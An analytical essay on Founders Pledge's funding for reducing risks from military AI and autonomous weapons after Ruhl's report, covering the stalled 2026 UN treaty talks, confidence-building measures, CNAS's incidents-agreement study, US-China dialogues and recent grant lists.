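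Stop Killer Robots has since begun to work on AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems as well, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Ruhl had complained that large organizations overlooked such software, so the field is somewhat less neglected than it was in 2022. But the campaign still focuses on the automation of harm, says little about nuclear stability, and has a binding treaty as its primary objective.

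### The UN conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. It would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The convention's members met in Geneva in the third week of November to decide what should follow their expert group's work. By the middle of that week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

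Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year, but the majority did not get its way. Løvold (2026) describes the week in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the supporters began to make concessions, and the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

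The members were left with only a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status nobody had settled. Ziegler (2026) likewise records in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

This is strong evidence for Ruhl's judgement that a ban through the UN talks was not tractable, but weaker evidence against treaties in general, because supporters could now negotiate one elsewhere, as they did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it out of fear of Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still make the weapons less acceptable and protect some civilians, though it would do little about a crisis between nuclear powers.

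### Whether the great powers would accept anything less

The great powers may be no more willing to accept confidence-building measures than a ban, even though the measures require much less of governments. At the summit on responsible military AI held in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged governments to share information about how they oversee such weapons. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

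Ruhl could answer that a summit of 85 countries is the kind of inclusive gathering he had told donors to avoid. Talks between the two main rivals have led to an agreement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Founders Pledge notes that the same position entered US law a few weeks later. But the two leaders probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither appeared to be planning to hand the decision to a machine. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, some observers expected at the time that the new American administration would favour arms control and international cooperation, but the year went differently.

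Chinese officials have long suspected that rules for encounters at sea would make it safer for the US Navy to operate close to China's coast, and they would rather it stayed away. The Soviet Union had less reason to worry about this in 1972, because its own fleet was by then sailing all over the world.

Great power reluctance is therefore an obstacle to the confidence-building measures Ruhl favoured as well, and in one respect a greater one. An agreement between the United States and China requires both to sign, whereas a treaty among willing countries can bind its members without either. Nearly six years after Horowitz and Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement, the two governments have not concluded one.

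Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states are stuck on whether to negotiate a binding treaty and need a more nuanced approach. Governments can pursue a treaty and confidence-building measures at once, but a donor with a fixed sum has to divide it. One advantage of Ruhl's advice is that research and draft rules can be kept ready until governments want them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on rules at sea only after years of collisions. A scare involving autonomous systems might change minds in the same way. But the collisions of the 1960s put sailors' lives at risk, and the loss of a few drones may not frighten governments enough to act.

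## The organizations and projects funded afterwards

The executive summary of Ruhl's report recommends kinds of work to fund but names no organizations. Founders Pledge later explicitly linked two projects to the report: a new research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and a CNAS study of the incidents agreement. It also supported a series of unofficial talks between Americans, Chinese and Russians, which fit the report's advice. Ruhl's later research on hotlines between governments also recommended such talks, so their link to the report is weaker.

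### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Founders Pledge gave $1.86 million to start the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which studies the dangers of new military technology. The lab opened in 2022, the year of Ruhl's report, according to Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley professor, founded the lab and runs it. Most of the money probably came from Founders Pledge's members, because the GCR Fund did not exist until October 2022 and gave away only $322,170 in its first year, according to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also mentions some targeted grants from the Fund to the lab.

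Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* gives the charity's reasons for funding the lab. Founders Pledge expected the lab to work on several problems and remedies that Ruhl's report had highlighted, including AI in nuclear command and control, other risks to strategic stability, and confidence-building measures. The lab's scholars had already studied nuclear command systems with the US State Department and confidence-building measures with UNIDIR. Founders Pledge also hoped that the lab's graduates would take jobs in government, the national laboratories and technology companies, and so ease the talent shortage that Ruhl had complained about.

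Founders Pledge also favoured the lab because it thought the lab would be freer to criticize government programmes than institutes that depend on government money. It pointed to Reddie's argument that policymakers had exaggerated the race to build hypersonic missiles. However, the lab belongs to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance (BISG), which signed a research agreement with the FBI in April 2023. BISG (2024) also reported that the lab was training US military and security officials. These ties may help the lab's ideas reach people who can use them, but they could also make criticizing the government more awkward.

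Ruhl joined the lab's external advisory board to help keep it to its mission. In February 2023 the lab and OpenAI's geopolitics team held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. The proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), deal with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The participants considered how such models might cause accidents, escalate a conflict by mistake, help weapons spread or interfere with diplomacy. This extended Ruhl's preferred remedy beyond weapons to commercial software, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Ruhl later described the paper as an exception in a literature that mostly praised confidence-building measures in the abstract.

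Military AI is only part of the lab's work. Its researchers published 19 journal articles in 2023, and its projects cover topics from plutonium production to submarine sales. In early 2024 it presented what Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* calls the first public evidence of how leading Chinese AI labs evade American export controls on advanced chips. This is useful, but it has little to do with preventing accidents between two armed forces. Closer to Ruhl's concerns is a project with Aguirre's organization, the Future of Life Institute, which Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (2025) announced in October 2025. It examines how AI development in the United States and China could lead to escalation.

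### The new fund and the CNAS project

Ruhl announced the GCR Fund on 26 October 2022, around the sixtieth anniversary of the Cuban missile crisis. The Fund was to cover everything from pandemics to nuclear war, and Ruhl's *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) mentioned an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement as something the Fund might support. He hoped such an agreement would make military AI less destabilizing in the near term and give later efforts to govern AI something to build on. Aguirre had made a similar argument for a treaty.

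In 2023 the Fund gave CNAS $100,000 to find out whether an incidents agreement was feasible. A fund at the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden gave CNAS another $100,000, on the advice of Founders Pledge, to test the ideas at a workshop. CNAS already had some experience with the subject from its working group on confidence-building measures, which Open Philanthropy had funded in 2021.

The workshop took place in Washington shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to compete with China by fielding thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Officials, military officers, scholars and people from AI companies discussed a draft paper with Paul Scharre and Thomas Shugart, a CNAS fellow who studies undersea warfare. Some participants had recently taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts and described what they thought Beijing would accept.

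Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution then ran an exercise about a crisis in 2030. In the scenario, China was holding live-fire drills in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had many autonomous systems in the area. Participants worked in groups to consider how the crisis would unfold if governments had adopted different confidence-building measures beforehand. Ruhl, who attended, thought the exercise exposed several places where the draft needed work. Such an exercise can reveal a badly designed rule, but it is weak evidence of how real commanders would behave.

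At the end, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day thinking about confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems than on all previous days combined. Ruhl agreed, according to Founders Pledge. The guess is hard to believe, given the earlier working group and the paper by Horowitz and Scharre, but it suggests how little detailed work existed. Much of the earlier writing went no further than calling such measures promising. The CNAS draft went through the existing agreements clause by clause, which is how its author found the gap in the 2014 US-China memorandum.

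### Shugart's recommendations

CNAS published Shugart's finished report in March 2024. He thought armed forces would almost inevitably deploy lethal autonomous weapons in large numbers at sea and in the air. In a war each side would try to jam the other's communications, and a drone that cannot reach its operator has to act alone or stop being useful. He therefore preferred rules of behaviour to a ban, and wanted to build them on agreements both countries had already accepted.

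He advised the United States to begin without waiting for China. It would declare which rules its own uncrewed systems follow, and allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines would announce similar measures. American negotiators would then propose small changes to the existing agreements with China, and only after that a fuller deal. Under the fuller deal, the two countries would:

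- provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could communicate with uncrewed ones, where feasible
- avoid blinding the sensors or control links of each other's uncrewed systems
- operate uncrewed aircraft in ways that minimize the danger to other aircraft
- keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ships, aircraft and submarines.

Either government could exempt its uncrewed systems from these rules at any time, except for the rule on nuclear weapons. Shugart also suggested closing some areas to armed uncrewed systems and creating a way to signal that an operator had lost control of one.

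Because the two countries trust each other so little, he wanted each to be able to verify the other's compliance with the rules. A navy can see a drone boat's location, speed, lights, markings and behavior near other ships, and sometimes whether it is armed. It cannot see whether a person is steering, whether the software will return fire or whether there is a nuclear weapon on board. It may not know who owns the boat, how many others are nearby or how the owner would react to losing one.

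This division counts against some of the measures already proposed. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are, but nobody could tell from the outside whether a marking was accurate. A promise never to fire first depends on software and orders that a rival cannot inspect. Shugart's own rule against nuclear weapons on uncrewed systems is unverifiable too, yet it is the only rule he would not let either government suspend. The best argument for it is the one the US commissioners made for their pledge on nuclear launch, which is equally unverifiable.

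China may object even to rules that can be checked. Shugart notes that Western governments tend to see verification as a way to build trust, while Chinese officials tend to think trust has to come first. They also suspect that inspections favour the stronger side.

Shugart was more cautious about the history than Ruhl, who had written that confidence-building measures have a track record. Shugart wrote that successful agreements are rare. India and China had several agreements to limit forces along their disputed border, but their soldiers still killed each other there in 2020. The soldiers fought with fists and clubs, however, and Shugart thought the agreements might have kept the death toll down.

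Shugart also warned that the United States and China might set the rules aside in a crisis, when they would be needed most. Governments might then want to use drones freely because losing one matters so little. Shugart described uncrewed systems as a stabilizing "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to respond without putting lives at risk. Bogosian had made much the same point in 2017. Broken rules could also make matters worse if one side treated the violation as a reason to retaliate. Shugart argued for the measures on the grounds that they make such a crisis less likely by preventing incidents in ordinary times.

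Founders Pledge continued to support CNAS, but for other work. Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists a grant for research on preparing for AI crises. In 2025 the Fund gave CNAS $250,000 for talks on AI governance among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Companies in these countries make much of the equipment needed for advanced AI, whereas the earlier project had aimed to prevent incidents between rival navies. Good Ventures lists a grant of $8.3 million in June 2025 to CNAS's AI Security and Stability Program, about 40 times what the project on the incidents agreement had received.

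### Talks between rival powers

In his report, Ruhl had suggested starting with talks between two countries. In September 2023, he wrote in *AMA* (Ruhl, 2023), a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the United States and China had only one unofficial or semi-official dialogue on strategic nuclear issues. He estimated that another would cost about $250,000 a year.

Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, ran the existing dialogue but had lost its US government funding for it in 2019. Outside donors gave it $200,000 on the advice of Founders Pledge, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, and the group met in person for the first time in five years. In 2025 the GCR Fund gave Pacific Forum $250,000 to launch talks that would also include Russia. These talks cover nuclear weapons, grand strategy and catastrophic risks.

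Several grants went to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. Members of Founders Pledge gave $160,000 for talks at its centre in Beijing in October 2023. In January 2024 outside donors paid $2,504,000 for a project called "Averting Armageddon". Later that year Founders Pledge began to organize a further $300,000, partly from the GCR Fund, for a project on the catastrophic risks of AI competition between the United States and China. It includes unofficial talks, briefings for officials, and work with AI companies on safety in any future partnership with the government. The project addresses Ruhl's fear of a race to build artificial general intelligence.

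The Fund also supported US-China talks on AI run by the organization INHR. A $200,000 grant in 2025 shifted the focus of the talks toward biosecurity, AI agents and artificial general intelligence.

So many talks were under way that some officials complained they could not tell who was discussing what. Founders Pledge worked with the US National Academy of Sciences to create the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a twice-yearly forum for people involved in such talks, to reduce duplication and find subjects that no one was discussing. Founders Pledge arranged a $429,000 grant for the Conclave in 2024.

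### The pledge on nuclear launch

In the charity's 2026 retrospective, Lerner connects this work with Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's November 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch. He writes that the GCR Fund had paid for US-China AI dialogues that "preceded" the promise, and that it came out of years of patient and often boring work.

The timing fits. At the meeting in Beijing in October 2023, American and Chinese scholars drew up recommendations for a summit between Biden and Xi the following month. At that summit, the two presidents reopened talks between their armed forces and agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Lawfare. They made the promise on nuclear launch a year later.

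But there are other explanations. The NSCAI had recommended a pledge of this kind in March 2021, before Founders Pledge hired Ruhl, and Horowitz and Scharre had discussed the idea two months earlier. After the 2023 summit, the two governments could also discuss it through an official channel. Many other organizations were running unofficial talks, as the need for the Conclave shows, and any of them could claim that their talks came before the promise. The Beijing meeting also differs somewhat from the case Lerner describes, because members paid for it directly and it dealt with relations between the two countries more broadly.

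Lerner doesn't show that the dialogues had an effect, which would require tracing the idea or its wording from a meeting to the negotiators, or finding an official who changed position because of a meeting. Such evidence may exist without being public, since unofficial talks are often confidential. The dialogues may well have helped, but it is impossible to tell whether Biden and Xi would have made the same promise without them.

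### Grants in 2025 and 2026

The GCR Fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025. The amounts here are rounded.

| Recipient | Grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | Ways to end a nuclear war once it has started |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | US-Russia-China talks on nuclear weapons and catastrophic risks |
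| CNAS | $250,000 | Talks on AI governance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| INHR | $200,000 | US-China talks on advanced AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | Expertise on AI and biosecurity for the US government |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US-China talks on artificial general intelligence |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control negotiators about advanced AI |
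| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| Brookings Institution and Hoover Institution | $50,000 | Sharing the results of US-China AI talks with officials |
| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Private diplomacy among nuclear experts |

More than half of the money went to talks or to spreading their results. None of the projects was mainly about autonomous weapons. The largest comes fairly close to Ruhl's concerns because, according to Founders Pledge, it includes research on "dead hand" systems, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter, and on how AI agents might affect negotiations to end a war. That project grew out of Ruhl's research on limiting a nuclear war after it begins. He remained co-lead of the Fund into 2026, after moving to Coefficient Giving.

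The Fund received $8.25 million in 2025, about five times what it gave away, and had nearly $7.5 million in hand in early December. Much of the money arrived late in the year, and Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it over the following quarters, so the unspent balance is consistent with Ruhl's 2023 statement that his field lacked money more than talent.

In the first half of 2026, Founders Pledge made five grants for work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) puts the total at about $1.16 million, including $200,000 that members of the Founders Pledge community contributed directly. FAR.AI received $500,000 and Apart Research $200,000 to test whether models manipulate people. The tests were for the European Union's AI Office, which was due to gain enforcement powers in August.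 The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard that lets people compare test results across models.

The other two grants funded political work and coordination. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience got $100,000 for polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, got $301,600 to help about 130 organizations coordinate their work on AI and biosecurity.

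None of the five grants concerns weapons or military decision-making, but the list covers only Founders Pledge's frontier AI grants, so it does not by itself show that the organization had turned away from military AI. The grants also continue a separate line of research, in which Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* had already recommended FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.
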